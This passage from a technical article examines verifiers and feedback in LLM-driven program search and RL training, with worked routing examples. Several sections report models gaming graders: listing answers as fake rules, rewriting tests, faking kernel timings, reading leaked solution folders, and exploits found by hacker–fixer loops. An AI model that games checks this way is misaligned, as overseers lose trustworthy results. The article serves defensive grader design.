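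Only the search on the combined configuration problem, the hardest of the three, used the protocol and reported the violated constraints. For house configuration and metal cutting, the evolved programs solved every test instance without either, so detailed constraint messages were evidently unnecessary there, although they might have sped up the search. Semmelrock and colleagues leave ablations to future work, so nobody knows how much the protocol helped on the combined problem.

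### Taking the diagnosis away

*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a general search system in which the evaluator returns a score and, optionally, "side information", which can be any text, data or image that helps a language model understand a result. For packing 26 circles, it includes the positions and radii, the size of every overlap, how far circles cross the edge, and a picture. When these details showed that the radii had collapsed, the model switched to linear programming, an exact method for choosing the best radii for given centres.

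Without side information, the best packing scored about 2.48, or 93.96% of the best score of 2.636. That is a large gap on a problem where the leading systems differ in the seventh decimal place.

The effect on GPU kernels was even larger. With side information, 10 of 31 kernels were at least 10% faster than PyTorch, compared with 4 when the model saw only the score. The average speed-up was 4.11× with side information and 1.15× without. If the average covers all 31 kernels, the ten fast ones must average more than ten times PyTorch's speed, because none of the other 21 reached 1.1×. Speed-ups that large need the checks for faked timings and narrow test inputs described earlier. The side information also included excerpts from NVIDIA's programming documentation, so the comparison measures the combined effect of reference material and error messages.

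*Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a third ablation. In its system, one language-model agent reads the record of each run and writes a diagnosis, such as "overlaps between circles 1 and 12". Another agent uses the diagnosis to propose three new programs. The table gives average scores over ten runs, with OpenEvolve for comparison. Each problem has its own scale, and higher is better.

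| Problem | Full system, 300 programs | Without diagnosis, 300 programs | OpenEvolve, 300 programs | Full system, 1,000 programs | OpenEvolve, 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 0.952 | 0.657 | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| Collecting items in a maze | 25.8 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Minimising a function | 1.511 | 1.330 | 1.519 | 1.514 | 1.519 |
| Hospital power and grid repairs | 0.654 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.694 | 0.681 |

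Removing the diagnosis cut the circle-packing score by 31%, so the system depends heavily on its diagnoses. A different search would gain less from them, since OpenEvolve, which has no such diagnostic agent, scored 0.903 with the same number of programs.

The last two columns show that by 1,000 programs, OpenEvolve had overtaken the full system on seven of the eight problems tested, all except hospital power. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to OpenEvolve's population of programs, which preserves different approaches, while their own system improves one program at a time. Detailed diagnosis is therefore most valuable when each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute and only a few programs can be tried. A designer can also combine it with a population, as CheckMate does.

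### Weaker and mixed results outside optimisation

Some of the most detailed comparisons of feedback use tasks without a feasible region to search, but they still show ways in which explanations can fail.

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, evolved programs that shop on a simulated website according to a customer's request. The search had no access to the true reward, so a separate judge program estimated it and could add a written diagnosis. On the shopping tasks used during the search, the average reward was 0.698 with diagnoses and 0.658 without. On held-out tasks, it was 0.687 with diagnoses and 0.661 without. Teng and colleagues call the gain uncertain because they ran few searches.

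Criticism can mislead a model. In one example, a customer wanted a rug measuring 2 ft 3 in by 6 ft for less than $130, and the program bought one that was 2 ft by 8 ft for $100. A judge with a fixed list of criteria correctly reported that the size was wrong, but also objected to the price. A model that followed this criticism would spend effort on a requirement its program already met. The verifier for a delivery route calculates its messages from the plan, so it makes such mistakes only if its code is wrong. The risk returns if a language model rewrites those messages as advice.

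Summaries can also lose the detail that matters. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, had a coding agent improve the program that sends texts to a language model for classification. They compared three kinds of feedback: scores, scores with a written summary, and full records of every call to the model. *Meta-Harness* (2026), the work they build on, had run a similar comparison. Accuracies are percentages:

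| Feedback | Best, Mukherjee and Tanjim | Best, *Meta-Harness* | Median, *Meta-Harness* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 41.0 | 41.3 | 34.6 |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| Full traces | 57.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 |

Mukherjee and Tanjim suggest that summaries hide which of several calls caused a failure, so the agent rewrites too much. Full traces have a large advantage in both papers, but the evidence that summaries do harm is weaker, because in *Meta-Harness* the median with summaries was slightly higher than with scores alone.

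Even the advantage of traces may depend on the task. Across ten kinds of task, Mukherjee and Tanjim's system averaged 0.611 with traces and 0.604 with only a single number as feedback. The averages were identical on the seven tasks that tested ability, so the small difference came from the other three, which were about refusing unsafe requests.

In *Evo-Harness* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used feedback from each failure to write general guidance for later tasks instead of repairing the failed answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, it fixed 67.33% when it had learned only whether each attempt passed and 67.00% when it had also seen error messages and test failures, a difference of one bug. On CL-Bench, which has 1,899 reasoning tasks, the detailed feedback was clearly better, with 34.02% against 29.86%.

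Wei and colleagues suggest that detailed errors may have tied the guidance too closely to particular bugs. A difference of one bug out of 300 is too small to support this explanation, but it does show that the details added no measurable benefit there. On both benchmarks, the model's feedback on its own work was worse than no guidance. A designer who can't provide detailed messages should therefore still report the verifier's real verdict.

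### The model repairs what the grader reports

A loop that reports only crashes produces programs that run but may give wrong answers. In the CP-SynC-XL experiments, revision mostly turned crashes into answers without checking whether those answers were right. If every error message concerns a file format or a time limit, nothing prompts the model to look for a missing constraint.

Reporting only the first violation leads the model to fix violations one at a time. In the delivery example, suppose the verifier stops once it finds the overloaded van. The model corrects the loading test, but its program still skips any customer who doesn't fit, so it now leaves out B instead of C. The new plan no longer overloads the van, but the verifier now reports that B is missing. If the verifier had reported both violations at once, the model could have made both repairs in the same round. With a limit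 of ten rounds, the model might use them all repairing a program with several independent faults before anyone learns how good the program's routes are.

A verifier can check the structure of the answer first and then test every constraint, even after one has failed. On a large instance it might find thousands of violations, and listing them all would fill the prompt with near-identical lines. A count of violations for each constraint, with the worst case and one typical case, would show the model the pattern without the repetition.

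A grader can still report on each requirement separately when the requirements are written in ordinary language. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a language model split vague instructions into individual requirements. A judge model then gave a yes-or-no verdict on each and explained what was missing. A routing problem doesn't need the splitting step, because its constraints are already separate.

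Feedback also makes a search better at pursuing a badly chosen objective. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) evolved programs that use a language model to rank search results. After each change, the system recorded which functions and constants had changed and how every measured quantity had moved, including cost, but the score counted only ranking quality. Ranking quality was 7.2% higher than in the same search without these records, but the programs used 71,800 tokens (units of text that the model processes) per query instead of 53,700.

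The feedback showed how the model's changes affected token use, but nothing rewarded the model for reducing it. When the score included token use, the programs with the extra feedback used 11% fewer tokens than those without it, and their rankings were slightly better. A warning in the feedback therefore can't replace a term in the score or a constraint. For example, if a route must finish by six o'clock and late arrivals are reported but not penalised or rejected, the search can still accept them.

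Good guidance improves the programs a model writes during search, as well as the final choice among them. In the shopping experiments, searches guided by an evolved judge reached an average reward of 0.780, compared with 0.697 for searches guided by the judge with fixed criteria. Picking the best program from each of the fixed-criteria searches would have raised their average only to 0.705, so most of the difference came from the programs the model wrote during the search.

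### Fitting the instances in the messages

Repeated feedback on a few instances can raise a program's scores on them without making the program better. Selection alone can cause this. Suppose all programs are equally good, but each one's score varies randomly between instances with a standard deviation of σ. An average over five instances then has a standard deviation of σ/√5, or about 0.45σ. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten programs will appear on average about 0.69σ better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 1.45σ better. Real programs in one search resemble each other, so the effect is usually smaller, but it still grows with the length of the search.

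Detailed error messages also let the model tailor its program to the tests more directly. If the model reads that its program fails on the instance with 47 customers, it can write a special rule for 47 customers. The GPU kernel that skipped its calculation only at the test's exact dimensions used a rule of this kind.

The shopping experiments may show such fitting. Diagnoses raised the average reward by 0.040 on the tasks used during the search, but by only 0.026 on held-out tasks. Teng and colleagues consider the gain itself uncertain, so the difference could be due to chance. Stored answers probably don't explain HeuriGym's rise from 0.235 to 0.420, because its final results come from held-out instances.

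If a generator can produce new instances, the grader can replace some of its test instances each round and explain failures only on the current ones. Scores from different rounds are then harder to compare, so the search also needs a fixed set of instances for ranking programs. For that set, the grader should return scores but no details of the instances.

### What the model can learn about the grader

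The strongest argument for hiding the grader's code is that models exploit what they can see. METR's 2025 report on reward hacking found far more hacking on tasks where the model could see the whole scoring function than on tasks that only described how the scoring worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues' GPU kernel test is a closer comparison because the tasks stayed the same, and hiding the test inputs disabled the known hacks. But the test hid inputs rather than scoring code, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of showing the code.

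A designer can explain violations in terms of the problem, without revealing the grader's code. For example, "The trip to A and B carries 9 crates, but the limit is 8" contains only information that the model could work out from the task description and its own answer. An error trace from inside the verifier, however, can reveal which function counts the stops and how. Feedback should therefore include the full trace through the model's program and stop where the grader's code begins.

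Detailed error messages also help people find false rejections. If a faulty verifier rejects full vans and returns only "infeasible", the model just learns to avoid full vans. The message "The trip to B and C carries 8 crates, but the limit is 8" would expose the mistake to anyone who reads it.

Hiding the code can cause false rejections if it also hides an output convention, as in the kidney exchange problem. The designer should put such conventions in the task description and repeat them in the error message, since revealing the required format doesn't help a program evade a constraint.

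Hiding the verifier's rules also becomes less effective as the search goes on. If a split order passes without an error, that shows the model that the verifier doesn't check for split orders. Ten pass-or-fail results can narrow the possible values of an unknown tolerance to about a thousandth of their original range, if the program halves the range each time. An evolutionary search makes thousands of such queries and can find a gap in the checks even if nobody meant to look for one, as AlphaEvolve did with sampled constraints.

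The value of hiding the verifier's code therefore depends on what the verifier leaves unchecked. An exact check of 26 circles covers every pair and every edge, so a model that reads the code learns only the rules of the problem. If the verifier samples points or runs a handful of test inputs, its code shows which cases go unchecked. The designer should then hide the code and the final instances during the search, although it can be worthwhile to show the code beforehand to a model whose job is to attack the grader.

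## What training on a grader's reward teaches

Training on a grader's scores has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Error messages affect what the model writes only while they are in its prompt.

### From scores to weights

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and its weights give every possible next token a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring programs more probable.

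Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, μ the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ.

The procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer's tokens. It then adjusts the weights in proportion to the advantage, making those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a program combines good routing code with a trick, training reinforces both.

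Suppose a model writes four programs for the delivery round, and the verifier counts the stops without checking which customers they serve. The table shows the advantages under two reward rules. The first gives 1 for a pass, and the second gives 18 km divided by the plan's distance. Both give 0 for a failure.

| What the program returns | Reward for passing | Advantage | Reward by distance | Advantage |
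|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, then B and C (18 km) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.74 |
| A twice, then C, and nothing for B (14 km) | 1 | +1 | 1.29 | +1.23 |
| All three customers in one overloaded trip | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Nothing, because it crashes | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.98 |

With the pass-or-fail reward, the plan that never delivers to B gets the same advantage as the best valid plan. With the distance reward, it gets a larger advantage because skipping B shortens the route. Capping the reward at 1, as HeuriGym does with its quality measure, would make the two plans' advantages equal again.

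The gap does more damage when the model can't produce a valid answer. If the plan without B is the only one of the four that passes, its advantage under the pass-or-fail rule rises from 1 to 1.73, and the group contains no valid answer to reinforce.

Partial credit also changes the model when no answer is valid. ThetaEvolve's staged scores give −0.2 to a program that crashes and −0.1 to one that returns an invalid solution. If three programs crash and the fourth returns overlapping circles, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a single valid answer would get among three failures. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so a small bonus for a less serious failure can influence training as much as a large reward for success.

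If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This also happens when all four exploit the same gap, so training on that reward can't correct the habit once every answer shows it.

False rejections also push the model in the wrong direction. If the verifier rejects full vans, the 18 km plan gets a negative advantage whenever another answer in its group, such as the 22 km plan, passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) mathematically analyses such errors in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a program can check. It derives conditions under which training raises the verifier's average reward while the share of correct answers falls.

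### Lists that pass as rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a short rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

Some models instead listed the answers: train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. Others disguised the list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars.

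Extensional verification only checks whether an answer gives the right label for each listed train, so it accepts an answer that just lists names. Isomorphic verification renames the trains and cars, keeps their colours and other attributes, and tests the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. The stricter check rejects no valid answers, because a rule about attributes doesn't depend on the names.

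Helff and colleagues counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the extensional check and failed the isomorphic one. The puzzles come in four levels of difficulty, with 250 at each level:

| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Hardest puzzles passed by a shortcut | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 83 |
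| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0% | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, an extensional grader would have passed about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers, 68% of GPT-5 mini's at high effort and 50% of GPT-5's, ranking the three models in the reverse of the correct order.

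Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR. None of the eight models they classed as trained without it took any. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, so the researchers partly presumed which models had RLVR. RLVR also doesn't always produce shortcuts. Olmo-3 was trained with it and took none, though its successor, Olmo-3.1, took 13 after longer RLVR training.

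A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the extensional verifier and the other with the isomorphic verifier. In the copy trained with the extensional verifier, the rewards from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained with the isomorphic verifier, the difference stayed near zero. The runs differed only in the verifier, but there was only one run of each kind.

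### A few gamed examples in earlier training

Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, many of them written by a stronger model. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a faulty grader can do harm even at this stage, if developers use it to choose the solutions.

The task is an arithmetic game in which the model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model can edit two files, one with the problem and one with the test. It can pass by solving the problem, by changing the target to an easier one, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, which the training never uses, shows whether the model solved the original problem.

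OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test in the editable file. About 1.2% of these had gamed the test. The researchers trained smaller models on these 15,599 solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, with the same test as the reward.

Without the worked solutions, only two of eight models learned to game the test during reinforcement learning. When the solutions were included, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which hadn't learned to game it before, did so in over 96% of cases in the final evaluation. Both had almost never gamed it at the start of reinforcement learning, so checking them then would have missed the problem. Llama 3.1 8B still didn't learn to game the test, and some smaller models rarely did so.

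Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of gamed examples in collections of 2,000 solutions. In all three small models tested, gaming began rising rapidly sooner with 10% or 20% gamed examples than with 5%. The final rate of gaming for Llama 3.2 3B was about 80% regardless of the share. For Qwen2.5-3B, it was about 19% with 5% gamed examples and roughly half with 10% or 20%.

The habit carried over to HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The models could see up to three tests per exercise, and a language model judged whether solutions that passed had gamed the tests, for example by copying the expected answers into the code. The share judged to have gamed the tests rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models had learned to rewrite tests or change the problem, but on HumanEval they copied answers,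 so they had evidently learned something more general than a single method of gaming tests. The judge agreed with human reviewers only moderately to substantially, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Remedies during training

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to gaming. All of them brought gaming below 20%, but some also stopped the model from solving problems. The share of problems it really solved fell to zero under a strict prompt that forbade changes to the tests, and settled near 40% under a milder one. Inoculation prompting, which instructs the model to exploit the loophole during training and removes the instruction afterwards so that the model associates gaming with the instruction, did somewhat better.

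Removing the gamed examples before training worked best. Gaming stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems. This method needs a reliable check, but the check only has to run once, on a fixed set of examples. That is easy for most optimisation problems, because a strict verifier can re-examine every stored solution before training.

Penalising gamed answers in the reward also preserved real performance, and larger penalties suppressed gaming better. On HumanEval, increasing the penalty cut the share of gamed answers from 38% to 15%. This supports the view that rewarding gaming in one task had caused gaming in the other.

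The GRPO formula suggests why the size of the penalty matters. Even the largest penalty in the experiment, 0.75, left a gamed answer with a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure got 0 (ignoring a small reward for format). In a group with one honest success, one gamed answer and two failures, the gamed answer's advantage is −0.15, so training discourages it slightly. With a penalty of 0.5, its advantage would be positive. If the group has a third failure instead of the honest success, the gamed answer's advantage is 1.73 even with the penalty of 0.75. To discourage gaming on problems that the model can't solve, the grader must give a gamed answer a lower reward than an honest failure.

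The penalty for gaming has to allow for detector errors. Suppose a detector misses a tenth of gamed answers, which then get a reward of 1, while honest failures get 0. If caught answers also get 0, gaming averages 0.1, which is still more than an honest failure gets. If they get −1, gaming averages −0.8. But if the detector also wrongly flags a tenth of valid answers, the same penalty cuts their average reward from 1 to 0.8. Leaving flagged answers out of the update would be less harsh on honest answers, but it wouldn't train the model to avoid gaming.

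*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes a correction that requires reliable verdicts on only some answers. In simulations of simple one-step decisions, the correction reduced gaming and increased correctness. An optimisation grader could obtain these verdicts by running a slow, exact check on a sample of the solutions that passed a fast check.

### Proofs of weak specifications

A verifier that makes no mistakes can still reward the wrong thing. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. Programs that compiled but failed the proof check received a small partial reward, and programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier received none.

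On 265 held-out tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. A program that compiled but failed the proof check earned only 0.1, so at least 53% of the programs behind the final average must have passed. But Tan concludes that the rewards alone don't establish improved verification ability.

Tan examined the model's answers to five of the tasks. One specification required only that the result be zero or more, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another, about the area of a farm, included a function that computed the answer, and the model's program called it. That program is correct, but the model could have written it without learning to solve anything. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much of the rise came from specifications like these.

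Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for difficulty and for how well each specification matched its task, and kept 1,149 of them. Training on these raised the share of programs that passed from 9.7% to 31.1%. This gain is smaller than in the first experiment but more likely to reflect real skill. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the model could now read the verifier's errors and try again.

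### Skill that transfers to other problems

ThetaEvolve shows what training can achieve in optimisation when the grader is sound. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 150 steps on packing 26 circles, then used it without further training in an ordinary evolutionary search. On circle packing, it improved programs faster than the untrained model and beat that model's best score.

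On open mathematical problems it had never trained on, the trained model's average results were also clearly better than the untrained model's, and often matched or beat those of models trained on the problem itself. Its best results were only slightly better than the untrained model's.

A gap in the verifier is unlikely to explain the improvement from training. The circle-packing grader's tolerance can add only about 0.000016 to the score, while the average best score over three runs was 2.350 with training and 2.099 without. The other problems had their own graders.

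The model might have learned only to write its edits in the required format. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained it on another problem, the third autocorrelation inequality, with a reward for well-formed edits that changed the program. Lower scores are better on this problem:

| Training | Average best score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| Reward for the objective value | 1.6412 | 1.6053 |
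| Reward for format only | 1.6783 | 1.6744 |

Training on format did not help, so the model must have learned something more from the objective value. It may have learned techniques for numerical search, which all these problems need. The results don't show whether the skill would extend to a different kind of task, such as scheduling. The trained model came from the best of three runs, so a model from a typical run might transfer less well.

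When every attempt began from the same simple program instead of from earlier successes, training did worse than search without training. A single edit to the simple program almost never produces a near-record packing, so the model had few good answers to learn from.

### How often current models game a grader

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison of models that includes a test of reward hacking. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic all had reward hacking rates below 10%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest rate, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

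Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. The case for this is stronger in evolutionary search. If 0.8% of the programs in a search gamed the grader, a run of 1,000 programs would contain about eight, and the search could select a gamed program even if only one of them scored highly.

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the opportunities a test offers. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, covers ten categories of task, from mathematical research to office work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest, and 78% for Grok. The benchmark's paper warns that an agent with a low score may still cheat when given other opportunities.

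Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted one specific opportunity in 89 programming tasks. Each task included a folder with the reference solution and the tests, and software recorded whether the agent opened them. The researchers varied how much the prompt said about the loophole:

| Model | No warning | "Avoid unintended solutions" | Warning of an information leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
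|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

These figures are lower bounds on gaming, because the software recorded only use of the planted loophole. But the figures for runs without a warning may overstate dishonesty, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one case, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had used the files and offered to redo the work.

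A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models, and an explicit ban nearly eliminated it. But bans can have loopholes. When the prompt told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents, it ran the scripts inside and reasoned that running them wasn't reading. Designers can ban only the loopholes they know about, so the general warning is closest to normal use.

Roth and colleagues also ran the four models other than Gemini on two older tests. On ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, each of the four gamed 78% to 100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, none gamed more than 2%. GLM-5.2 gamed most often of the four in the folder test and least often on ImpossibleBench, so a model's rate on one test does not reliably predict even its rank on another.

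The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute found no clear link between ability and gaming in five models and considers training methods an important influence.

### From general coding to optimisation code

The weight update works the same way for every kind of task, so a model can learn bad behaviour from a gap in a routing verifier just as it can from a weak unit test. Experiments with GPU kernels support this. An early version of the Kevin model learned to copy the reference program because it received reward for doing so.

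The measured rates of gaming are much harder to apply to optimisation graders. In the arithmetic game and the folder test, models gamed the grader through files that a well-built optimisation grader would not let them access. The folder test includes a few scheduling and portfolio problems, but their planted loophole is the same leaked folder. A verifier that checks every constraint exactly also leaves less to exploit than three visible unit tests do.

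Optimisation tasks can make gaming more attractive in other ways. In a pass-or-fail test, a gamed answer scores no higher than an honest one, but when the reward depends on route length, an invalid route can score higher than the best valid one. Honest improvements are also rare near a record. In the train puzzles, shortcuts were most common where real solutions were hardest to find, and Roth and colleagues also saw more gaming on harder tasks.

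None of these experiments trained a model on an optimisation verifier with a known gap, so they can't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit one. The train experiment suggests that a developer could find out by scoring every answer during training with a second, stricter verifier that doesn't affect the reward. If the two scores start to diverge, as they did around step 250 for the trains, the developer can stop the run and inspect the answers that only the weaker verifier accepts.

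## Tightening a grader without rejecting valid work

A stricter grader is better only if its extra rejections are correct. The easiest way to stop every exploit is to reject every answer, so a designer who tightens a grader has to track both the false acceptance rate (the share of bad solutions it passes) and the false rejection rate (the share of good solutions it fails).

### Five broken plans and fourteen valid ones

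Measuring how often a verifier accepts invalid solutions and how often it rejects valid ones requires a set of known-bad solutions and a varied set of known-good ones. A simple way to build the known-bad set is to take a valid solution and break one constraint at a time. If an altered solution broke two constraints, the verifier could reject it for one while failing to detect the other.

Suppose programs for the delivery round list the crates left at each stop. The best plan takes 4 crates to A, then 5 to B and 3 to C on a second trip. It can be altered as follows:

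| Rule broken | First trip | Second trip | Third trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every customer gets a visit | A 4 | B 5 | |
| No customer gets two visits | A 4, C 3 | B 5, C 3 | |
| Each visit delivers the whole order | A 4 | B 4, C 3 | |
| A trip carries at most 8 crates | A 4, B 5 | C 3 | |
| The van stops only at listed customers | A 4 | B 5, C 3 | D 1 |

The known-good collection can include every valid plan here. The load limit allows three ways to group the customers into trips, and counting the possible orders of trips and stops gives 14 valid plans.

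The first version of the verifier checks that each customer receives at least the crates ordered and that no trip is overloaded. It doesn't catch the second visit to C or the stop at D. To catch both, the programmer adds a test that the stops match the customer list A, B, C, but forgets to sort the stops first, so the test rejects the same stops in a different order. The third version fixes this by sorting them.

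| Verifier | Broken plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and loads only | 2 of 5 | 0 of 14 |
| With the unsorted comparison | 0 of 5 | 12 of 14 |
| With the sorted comparison | 0 of 5 | 0 of 14 |

The second version accepts the best plan as most people would write it, so testing it on that one reference solution would not reveal any problem. Even the third version wrongly accepts a plan that leaves 5 crates with A, who ordered 4, because it checks only for deliveries that are too small. Testing a rule that requires an exact amount takes two altered solutions, one with too little and one with too much.

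A grader that makes no mistakes on n independent solutions could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, since a grader with that rate has a roughly 5% chance, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, of making no mistakes. To rule out a false rejection rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the grader therefore has to accept about 300 known-good solutions without rejecting any, and these have to resemble what models will submit.

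For *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 large optimisation tasks, the researchers ran each feasibility checker on every solution that the Gurobi solver had found and repaired the code until every solution passed. This can expose false rejections, but a checker that accepts everything would also pass this test. Fifteen PhD researchers then audited the tasks by hand, and the errors they flagged included checks that were incomplete or tested nothing.

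Rewriting correct answers is an easy way to make the known-good collection more varied. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. For a routing verifier, the equivalent is to reorder the trips, renumber the customers and write 8 as 8.0, if the task permits it.

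### One number for two errors

The survey combines the two rates in a single figure. If α is the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate, then

J = 1 − α − β.

If a pass is rewarded with 1 and a failure with 0, a correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − β and a wrong one receives α. J is the difference between these averages, so it measures how strongly the reward favours correct answers. When J is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones on average. The three delivery verifiers have J values of 0.60, 0.14 and 1 on the test collections, so the careless repair made the first verifier worse.

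Using J means assuming that errors are random, which is a poor assumption if a model can learn to cause them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with the wrong reward on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a maths test, against 76% with correct rewards. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger word, and the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. For a grader that guides a search or training, one repeatable false acceptance can therefore matter more than many scattered false rejections. But false rejections can be repeatable too, as with the verifier that fails every full van.

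### Attack, patch, validate

Altered solutions cover only the mistakes the designer thought of. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for others.

They began by auditing 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which an AI agent works by typing commands. They told three leading models to pass each task's tests without solving the task, and hid the verifier from them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. Some exploits read answers from unprotected files, some replaced system tools, and others imitated the output that the tests looked for. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, reports 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. Both papers report the same 3,632 successful exploits, so the difference seems to come from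 how the teams counted overlapping tasks. Both figures measure how many tasks a model can game when told to try, not how often models do so unprompted.

The hacker–fixer loop repairs such tasks in three steps:

1. **Attack.** One model, the hacker, tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and can read the verifier's code.
2. **Patch.** A second model, the fixer, studies the successful attack and changes the verifier to block it. It can also object that the supposed attack was a legitimate solution.
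3. **Validate.** A solver attempts the task honestly against the patched verifier. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again with the record of the failure.

The loop then attacks the patched verifier. It stops when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds. Fixers working on different tasks can share patches for code the tasks have in common.

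Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the known exploits, they gave the attacker descriptions of tricks that people and other models had already used:

| Share that passed | KernelBench, original | KernelBench, after the loop | KernelBench, after a further repair | Terminal Bench, original | Terminal Bench, after the loop |
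|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks using known exploits | 62% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 0% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench's 100 basic tasks share one verifier, so one good patch protects all of them. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks are far more varied. In this experiment, their tests also ran on the same virtual machine as the agent, so the agent could leave behind altered tools that the verifier would then use.

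The 0% result has two limitations. An attack on KernelBench counted as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12 times, so a fake speed-up of 5 times would not have counted. The attackers also never saw the hardened verifier. In the follow-up, which hardened KernelBench separately, 81% of Claude Opus 5's attacks succeeded when it could read the verifier, compared with none when it had only the task or a known exploit to work from.

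### The patch that blocked a way of compiling

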